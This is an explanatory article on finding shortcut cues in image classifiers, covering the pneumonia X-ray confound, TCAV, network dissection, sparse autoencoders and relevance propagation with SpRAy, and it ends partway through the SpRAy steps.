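# Finding spurious features in image classifiers with concept-based attribution, before and after sparse autoencoders

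## Shortcut cues and what it takes to find one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse", "tench" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most are neural networks, which are trained on a large set of labelled examples instead of being given hand-written rules. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns unrelated to the label's meaning, as when a network recognises horses from a photographer's tag. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious feature or a shortcut, and since about 2017 they have built several methods that search a network's internal activity for them. The newest methods use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break this activity into many separate pieces. Advocates say these methods find cues nobody had thought to look for.

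A case from radiology shows how ordinary testing can miss a shortcut cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on the standard test, which used new patients from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

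Most of the gap arises because an X-ray's hospital predicts its label. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each training hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. The test could not expose this because its images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the cue worked equally well on both sets.

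To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 at home and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at home and 0.641 in Indiana. (The Indiana figures are loose, since that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction is clear.)

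Testing at an outside hospital only partly solves the problem. A drop in the score does not show which cue caused it, and some cues are present at other hospitals too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. Such a network might do well at many hospitals but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency room patient who does not have a tube yet.

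### What counts as a shortcut cue

A shortcut cue is an image feature that correlates with a label in the data but is not part of what the label means. A core feature is a visual feature of the object or condition the label names, such as a bird's bill or the clouding of an infected lung. Correct predictions that rely on a shortcut cue are called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's face and failed when he could not see it.

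Researchers have interpreted "part of what the label means" differently. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature core if it is "always a part of the object definition", and spurious if it tends to co-occur with the object without being part of it. They adopted this wording after an earlier definition failed. In their first trials, they told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if one could remove it without changing the label. The workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog.

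In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call a signal spurious if it predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that produces the task's data. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, in a task where the network must estimate the patient's age.

The definitions agree on the tag but can disagree on cues whose link to the class exists in the world and not just in the dataset. Water in photographs of waterbirds is an example. The water is not part of the bird, so it is a shortcut cue on the object definition. But waterbirds spend their time near water, which affects how photographs of them come about, so one could argue that it is not a shortcut cue on the process definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced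 and contrasts them with sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. The survey counts both as spurious because the task is to judge the bird, and adds that someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would have to count the water as relevant and the bird's features as spurious. The chest tube is a similar case, since it is inserted to treat a collapsed lung but is not part of the lung's condition.

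The object definition has a further weakness in medicine, since many conditions can't be outlined in an image. Age is also a hard case, because it is not part of any lung disease but affects both the risk of disease and how the X-ray looks. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, accept that a network may use such an attribute legitimately, and that removing it may make the diagnosis worse. No formula determines where legitimate use ends. Adebayo and colleagues say that the decision takes domain expertise, which in these cases means a clinician who knows why the tube, the tag or the patient's age goes with the diagnosis.

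Definitions are no more consistent in the wider literature. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by why the researchers considered a correlation spurious. In 44% the reason was that it fails to carry over to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it (a paper could fall under several). Only 4% used the causal definition that statisticians would recognise. Bell and Wang also criticise the object definition because it treats the list of available labels as given. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a fish, but none for the angler holding it up, so the angler is "spurious" because of that list. This criticism seems right, and it means that any count of shortcut cues depends on how someone has defined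 the task.

### Looking inside a network

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one by multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero. The list a layer produces is that layer's activation for the image. A unit is one position in that list, either a neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in vision, a channel, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole picture. In the widely used ResNet-50, the layer just before the output has 2,048 units. The output layer multiplies each unit's value by a weight for each class and adds up the results to get a score for that class, such as "horse" or "pneumonia".

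A direction assigns a weight to each unit in a layer, and an image's score along it is the weighted sum of the units' activations. For example, if a layer has three units with activations (2, 0, 5), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. A higher score means the image has more of whatever the direction represents. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

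The units in a network come without labels, so people have to work out what each one responds to. They usually start by collecting a unit's top-activating images, the pictures in a dataset on which it responds most strongly, and looking for what they share. Often the images share several things, as when five pictures of animals on a shore all contain ground, water and sky. A heatmap can help distinguish between these. It gives each pixel an attribution, which is a score for how much that pixel contributed to an output or to a unit's response, and overlays the scores on the picture to show whether the high scores fall on the ground, the water or the sky.

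### Encoding is not reliance

A network encodes a cue if its activations alone are enough to tell whether the cue is present. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the prediction. A network can easily encode a cue without relying on it, because the output layer can discard most of the information it receives.

An experiment by Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, shows that finding an attribute encoded in a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. They took a network that detects disease on chest X-rays, froze everything except the output layer, and trained a new output layer to predict the patient's self-reported race. It reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. The same procedure gave 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained on everyday photographs and never on X-rays,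 and 0.67 to 0.75 with random weights. Failing to predict race from the disease network would therefore have been informative, but being able to predict it is expected whether or not the diagnosis depends on race.

Brown and colleagues found a similar result for age. They compared networks that detect fluid around the lungs, all of which encoded the patient's age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on data where age and diagnosis were unrelated, and by 47% per decade in networks trained on data that linked the diagnosis to old age.

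Showing that a network relies on a cue requires an intervention. Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to images that lack it and that the network assigns to another class, then count how many the network reassigns to the class associated with the cue. The prevalence experiment in the pneumonia study changed the training data instead.

One heatmap in that study highlights a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right. The heatmap comes from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, though Bell and Wang describe the token as something the separate pneumonia network had learned to detect. The heatmap shows that the token reveals the hospital, but so do most other regions of the image. On average, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. It is unknown which of these cues, if any single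 one, the pneumonia network used.

### Three jobs for a detection method

A method for finding shortcut cues therefore has to pick out a candidate, identify what it is, and show that the network relies on it. The pneumonia study gave strong evidence that the network relied on the hospital of origin, but did not identify what in the image indicated the hospital.

Proposing possible cues is difficult. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-room X-rays without error. They went through the images by hand before they noticed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one set was stored with its colours inverted. A list of possible cues drawn up beforehand would probably not have included this difference.

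How hard each job is also depends on the kind of cue. Some cues sit in one place, like a hospital tag, a ruler, or the plasters that appear mostly next to harmless moles in skin-cancer datasets, and a heatmap can point to them. Others spread over the image, like a blur or the slight shift in brightness between two scanners. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) class such shifts as non-localisable in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. For cues that spread, a heatmap may highlight the whole image without showing the viewer what the cue is. Attributes of the subject, such as gender or skin tone, occupy the same pixels as the core features. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network's representation of the colours that mark a dangerous mole can be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their heatmap-based method may miss gender and race.

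### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Inspecting units one by one can miss candidate shortcuts because many units respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by giving each feature a direction that runs across many units. A 2,048-dimensional space has at most 2,048 directions at exact right angles to each other but vastly more at nearly right angles, and features stored along these directions interfere little as long as few of them occur in any one image. If a unit responds strongly to dog fur and a little less strongly to plasters, its top-activating images will all show dogs, so someone inspecting them will miss the response to plasters.

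A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network, trained after the classifier is finished, that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ Σ a_j v_j + b

Each dictionary entry j, called a latent, has a fixed direction v_j and a strength a_j that varies by image. The offset b is the same for all images. Under the common top-k rule, the autoencoder computes a strength for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to bring the sum as close to x as possible. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used 30,000 latents with k = 64 on CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs, so about one latent in 500 is active for any image. The hope is that a dictionary this large has room for separate entries for fur and plasters, and that the limit of 64 makes each entry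 represent one recognisable thing.

The dictionary reconstructs activations only approximately. Whatever it misses goes into an error term, and a cue that ends up there is invisible to anyone who inspects only the latents. Training minimises the average error, which an entry for a faint or rare cue would reduce only slightly, so the dictionary may not include one. The procedure also doesn't use the classifier's predictions. An active latent is therefore evidence that the classifier encodes a feature, but doesn't show that the feature affects its predictions. Dreyer and colleagues criticise earlier work for not examining how latents drive particular predictions.

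Two claims support using these dictionaries to find shortcut cues. The first is that they propose candidates nobody thought to name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that sparse autoencoders have done worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts specified in advance, but argue that their strength is discovering unknown ones. An "unknown" concept here may be a familiar one, as long as the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer. Dreyer and colleagues similarly object that older work on CLIP relies on predefined lists of concepts, which overlook features that come from biases in the data. The second claim is that latents separate cues that single units mix, so a person can identify each cue.

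Both are plausible, though the positive results that Peng and colleagues describe in detail come from text, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. The contrast between known and unknown concepts also makes sparse autoencoders look slightly better than they should, because it compares them with methods that need a named concept to begin with and so could never propose an unnamed cue. A fairer comparison is with methods that need no names and predate the use of sparse autoencoders on vision models. Some of these group images by unusual heatmaps. Others, as Pahde and colleagues recount, split a layer's activations into directions with standard statistical tools such as principal component analysis.

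## Methods that test concepts a person has named: TCAV and network dissection

Two methods published in 2017 connect a network's activations to concepts a person has named in advance. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a class, such as "zebra", is to one concept, such as stripes. Network dissection gives each unit in a network the best-fitting label from a long list.

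### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by examples. To test for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The pictures don't have to come from the training data, and the method doesn't change the network.

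The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier has one weight per unit and divides the activation space with a flat boundary. Its weights form a vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side. This vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.

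The next step is to measure whether moving an activation along v raises the score for a class. Let h(a) be the class score that the rest of the network computes from an activation a. The sensitivity S of an image is the rate at which h changes as its activation moves a tiny step ε along v:

S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score rises with each unit, and the dot product weights those rates by v. If the gradient is (0.5, −1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score summarises this over a whole class:

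TCAV score = (number of class images with S > 0) / (number of class images)

A TCAV score near 1 means that a step towards stripes raises the classifier's zebra score for almost every zebra image. A TCAV score near 0 usually means that the step lowers the zebra score for almost every image, and 0.5 means that the step has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. Here there are two, so a 5% threshold becomes 2.5%. The test rejected some CAVs for dots that had produced high scores for zebras. However, a small difference from 0.5 can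 still pass if it is consistent. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs passes.

A relative CAV replaces the random pictures with pictures of competing concepts. For stripes, these might show dotted and meshed textures, so the resulting direction separates stripes from dots and meshes. This helps with related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs often point in similar directions.

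### Only the signs count

Suppose a class has four images, whose sensitivities to a concept are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −2.0. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that the concept supports the class. But the mean sensitivity is −0.485. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, which is a weakness when looking for shortcuts, because a cue may have little effect on most images but a large effect on a few.

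Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes of the sensitivities instead of their signs. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV doesn't do this because sensitivities have no fixed scale, so one can't know in advance whether a value such as 0.02 is small.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N for N random pictures. The TCAV score may still vary however large N is, because when an image's true sensitivity is zero, the small error left in the CAV determines whether the image counts as positive. More data shrinks that error without making its sign any less random. A researcher may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging s runs reduces the variance as 1/s, but with a fixed stock of pictures, more runs mean fewer pictures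 per run and a noisier CAV in each.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Each image contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, the four images above contribute 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.02, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.39. With α = 100, the score is 0.70, so it depends heavily on α. Schnoor and colleagues derive one setting that makes each contribution the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the noise in the CAV. This handles the instability well but doesn't fix the problem in the four-image example, since a well-measured sensitivity of 0.02 would still count almost as much as one of 2.0.

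### Sensitivity is local

TCAV comes closer to measuring reliance than a test of encoding does, because it involves the class score. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of the linear classifier, which shows whether the layer encodes the concept, from S, which shows whether the class score responds to it. But S describes the response to a tiny change in the layer's activations, not the effect of adding the cue to a picture or removing it.

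S can differ from how much the concept contributed to a prediction. Suppose the score for "waterbird" rises with the amount of water up to some level and then stays flat. On a picture full of water, S is zero, although removing the water would lower the score a lot. S can also be high on a picture that contains no water. As *Best of both worlds* points out, a high S shows that the gradient lines up with the CAV, not how much the concept contributed to this prediction.

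*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a case where the concept sensitivity even had an unexpected sign. The network learned from pictures with written captions, and no training picture of a dog had the caption "cat", so one would expect a step towards that caption to lower the score for "dog". But with a linear concept classifier like TCAV's, the sensitivity was positive on every image in the sample.

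### When a CAV points away from its concept

One reason scores can be misleading is that the linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of pictures, and the direction that separates them best is often not the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose a layer has two units, and a plaster in the picture raises unit 1 by 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the true plaster direction is (1, 0). Bright lighting, which is unrelated to plasters, raises both units by the same amount d, which varies from picture to picture. Pictures with a plaster then have activations (1 + d, d), and pictures without one have (d, d). Unit 1 alone can't reliably detect a plaster, because a bright picture without one can score as high as a dim picture with one. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the lighting and leaves 1 if there is a plaster and 0 if there isn't. A good classifier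 therefore has weights in the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the plaster direction.

Suppose a class has gradient (0, −1), so its score falls as unit 2 rises and doesn't depend on unit 1. A plaster has no effect on this class score. But with v left unscaled, S = (0, −1) · (1, −1) = 1 on every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, which is a false positive. For a class with gradient (1, 1), a plaster does raise the class score, but S = 0, so the same CAV misses a real effect.

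Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call anything unrelated to the concept, like the lighting here, a distractor. They work out how far a distractor pulls the weights. Let the concept lie along the first axis and the distractor at an angle τ from the second, and let both units have independent noise of variance σ². Among weight vectors proportional to (1, w₂), the one that gives the least noisy classifier output has

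w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45° and no independent noise, this gives −1, as in the plaster example. With σ² = 0.5, it gives −0.5, an error of about 27 degrees. The error is zero only if the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept direction.

Their remedy, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the prediction. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label t from the activations. A pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each unit's activation from t:

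v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation for pictures with the concept minus the average for pictures without it. In the plaster example, the lighting averages out, so the difference is (1, 0), which is correct.

To test the method against a known answer, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differ only in the concept, for example by adding a timestamp, and took the change in activations as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than ordinary CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. Ordinary CAVs were better at identifying which images contained the concept. These results suggest using the classifier's weights to test whether a network encodes a concept and the difference of averages to test its sensitivity to that concept.

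They also built a set of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the wing or the beak, defines each class, so an accurate network has to use that part. In two of three network types, pattern-based CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while ordinary CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third, every kind of CAV did equally well.

The remedy works only if the distractor is unrelated to the concept. If the pictures with plasters are also brighter, by 0.5 on average, the difference of averages becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the "plaster" direction again includes lighting. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. This is a large gap for shortcuts, because a shortcut cue by definition occurs together with something else.

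### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show what this does to TCAV scores. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes so that they could decide what defines each class. In one version of the dataset, only triangles can be red, though they can have other colours too. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape. TCAV gave red a high score for this class, but not when they removed the link between red and triangles. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used redness. The CAV for red pointed partly in the direction for triangles.

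This resembles a shortcut audit. Red occurs with a core feature, and TCAV scores the class as sensitive to red, though the network probably doesn't rely on it. Kim and colleagues had expected CAVs for related concepts to overlap and proposed relative CAVs to make use of that overlap. Choosing the pictures carefully should also help. For instance, comparing red triangles with green triangles keeps the shape constant. But the researcher has to know which accompanying concept to hold constant, and a photograph may contain dozens.

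The pictures without the concept matter nearly as much as those with it. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that random pictures gave poor CAVs for medical features, with 50 to 65% accuracy. When they switched to pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. But the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both had been compared with the same pictures. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

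A CAV can also encode position. In a convolutional layer, v has a separate weight for each channel at each position in the image. Examples with stripes only on the left therefore produce a CAV for stripes on the left, which is of little use for testing stripes on the right. A hospital tag that is always in the same corner would have the same effect, although in that case one might want the CAV to include position.

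### Different layers, different answers

A researcher also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In the network trained on coloured shapes, crosses appeared to count towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at another, although both layers encoded crosses with over 93% accuracy. In the skin-lesion network, a ruler in the picture seemed to favour a malignant diagnosis at one layer and oppose it at another. The two CAVs differed by less than 1% in accuracy, so a researcher would have no basis for choosing between them.

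Such outright conflicts are a minority. Nicolson and colleagues rate the agreement between layers from 0, where half the layers point each way, to 1, where all agree. The average was 0.84 for the coloured shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Still, 23% of the concept-class pairs for the shapes and 14% for ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

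Nicolson and colleagues also prove that some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. Two directions in different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a periodic one whose period is the first direction. The usual step of setting negative values to zero doesn't meet this condition. They think different layers represent different components of a concept, so the layers' scores measure different things. They don't think this rules out CAVs, and they recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the CAVs of related concepts are.

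Using the very last layers does not solve this problem. If only averaging and weighted sums remain between a layer and the class score, as at the end of ResNet-50, the gradient is the same for every image. All images then have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so its TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1.

### How network dissection works

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, start with the network's units rather than a class. To label the units, they merged five image datasets into a collection called Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

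1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record a map of where in the picture the unit responds, and how strongly.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the regions above the threshold. Call these regions M.
4. For each concept c, compare M with the labelled pixels L, by dividing their overlap by the area that either covers:

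   IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

5. If this "intersection over union" is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for the concept. If several concepts qualify, keep the one with the highest value.

Both sums run over all pictures in the dataset that have at least one label of the same type as c. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 200 pixels, the label "water" covers 500, and 50 pixels belong to both. The union is 200 + 500 − 50 = 650, and the score is 50/650 ≈ 0.077, so the unit counts as a water detector. This standard is lenient, since three quarters of the marked pixels lie outside the water and nine tenths of the water is unmarked.

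The cutoff of 0.04 has to be low because the marked regions cover only about 0.5% of the collection's total image area. Even a perfect detector can't reach 0.04 for a concept that fills much more than an eighth of that area, though the exact limit depends on which images the sums leave out. This makes cues that spread over the whole image harder to detect. Marking only the strongest responses also hides weaker ones, so a unit that responds to both fur and plasters may be labeled as a fur detector.

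Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the labels in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, using only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions. Some of the wrong labels were close to the human description. For example, one unit received the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Even an error this small could matter in a shortcut audit, because an auditor could conclude that the unit detects streets when it responds to horizontal lines in any scene.

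### Are single units special?

Labelling individual units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. Earlier work had suggested that random combinations of units were just as interpretable.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation Q to the layer, which turns every unit into a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because a network that first undoes it computes exactly the same predictions. When they dissected the rotated layer, the number of different concepts with a detector had fallen by 80%. The number fell by less when they rotated the layer only partway.

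Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both. They also retrained the upper layers of the places network. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones, so the network could learn the task about equally well from either.

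The experiment is convincing evidence that units in these networks line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, so the units are worth inspecting. But it doesn't compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept. Such a direction could still fit the concept better than any unit does, as superposition predicts, and Bau and colleagues themselves expected some concepts to need several units. A TCAV-style classifier looks for one such direction using examples that a person supplies, while a sparse autoencoder looks for many without them.

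A label from network dissection is also evidence only that a unit encodes a concept, because the procedure does not use the class scores. Zhou and colleagues go further and use the labelled units to explain individual predictions.

### The same network with different pictures

Both methods depend on a "probe" dataset, the labelled pictures that supply the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by explaining the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden.

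Ramaswamy and colleagues used network dissection to label 123 units twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 units received very different labels. For example, unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. When they checked the label from one dataset against the other, its score was usually below the 0.04 cut-off, which is evidence against the possibility that these units respond to both things.

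CAVs changed even more. For each of 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was below 0.1, although the classifiers behind the CAVs worked well, with a mean AUC above 0.85. The plaster example would lead one to expect this, because many directions can separate a concept from its surroundings, and the best one depends on those surroundings. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

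A simpler method in the same study fits the network's predictions with a weighted list of concepts. For cornfields, the list from Pascal included "dog" while the list from ADE20k did not, so someone auditing the network with Pascal might have reported dogs as a shortcut cue for cornfields. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. This is sensible, but if the training data links a cue to a class, a similar probe dataset will probably contain the same link, and the entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues describe comes back.

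### What a concept list leaves out

Both methods can identify only cues that someone has put into an example set or a label set. Bau and colleagues note that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if the concept is clear to a person. Broden's labels describe everyday scenes and objects, so a unit that responded to the metal token in a chest X-ray would get no label or a wrong one.

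Network dissection searches a list of concepts, so it can find a combination nobody expected, but it misses any concept that isn't on the list. TCAV only tests concepts that a person already suspects. The inverted colours of one of Mount Sinai's scanners would have been easy to test with TCAV, using ordinary and inverted X-rays as the two sets, but only after someone had noticed the inversion. TCAV is a quick and flexible way to check a suspicion, and Kim and colleagues used it that way on GoogLeNet, on a network that grades eye disease, and on networks trained on pictures with captions written into them.

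Making the list of concepts longer creates a statistical problem for TCAV. At a significance threshold of 2.5%, which corrects for only two hypotheses, about 25 irrelevant concepts in a thousand would pass by chance. Longer lists also make explanations harder for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32, and most participants wanted no more than 32. Many concepts on existing lists are also harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

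CAVs are more useful once a cue is known. In their later work on medical images, Pahde and colleagues compute a pattern-based CAV from a few images that contain an unwanted cue, then score every other image along that direction, as v · a. A person looks through the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels, and computes the CAV again. This can find many more images with the same plaster or ruler, with much less work than searching by hand. The first few example images have to come from a method that doesn't need the cue's name.

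## Methods that trace relevance through the network: spectral relevance analysis and concept relevance propagation

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for shortcut cues without a list of concepts. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups the heatmaps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of images. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) splits the heatmap of a single image into one heatmap per unit and describes each unit with example images. Both build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for computing heatmaps.

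### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides a class score among the pixels of an image. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. At each step, it splits a unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.

Let a_i be the activation of unit i, and w_ij the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer. The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij. If unit j has relevance R_j, then unit i receives

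R_i←j = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where the sum runs over all the units k that feed into j. The total relevance of unit i is the sum of what it receives from every j. The fractions for each j add up to 1, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the original class score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give this rule in the study that introduced SpRAy.

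Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 2 and 1. Hidden unit A adds the first pixel to twice the second, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. Hidden unit B adds the two pixels, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. The class score is A + 2B = 4 + 6 = 10, so A has relevance 4 and B has relevance 6. Half of A's activation came from each pixel, so its relevance of 4 splits into 2 and 2. Two thirds of B's activation came from the first pixel, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The first pixel gets 6 in total and the second gets 4, which still add up to 10.

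When some weights are negative, the rule can give a unit's inputs relevances far out of proportion to the unit's importance. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, which sum to 0.1. The rule then assigns relevances of 50 and −49, which still add up to 1. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. With their settings, the positive contributions together receive 2 times the unit's relevance and the negative ones receive −1 times that relevance, which here gives 2 and −1.

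Another variant, the flat rule, gives every input an equal share of the relevance, regardless of what it contributed. This rule conserves total relevance too, so conservation alone is no evidence that a heatmap is right. The heatmap also depends on which rule the researcher picks for each layer. High relevance is therefore a good reason to suspect that a network relies on a cue, but confirming this requires an intervention, such as editing the cue out of the image.

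LRP has an advantage over the gradients that TCAV uses because it divides up the score the network gave, while a gradient describes how a tiny change would affect that score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The LRP heatmaps highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall. The gradient maps missed the tunnel and highlighted the positions around the ball where its presence would most change the network's prediction. Someone looking for shortcut cues mostly wants to know which things in the picture produced the score, so LRP is the more natural choice.

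### How SpRAy groups the heatmaps

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and it can be misleading if only some images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a network's explanations can look valid on many images even though it relies on a shortcut cue in others. SpRAy processes a whole class at once:

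1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap by adding up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per image.
3. Build a graph in which every heatmap is a point, and link each one to the k heatmaps most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix described below, and read off the number of clusters.
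5. Assign each image to a cluster, and have a person look at pictures and heatmaps from each one.

The size of the grid matters little. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

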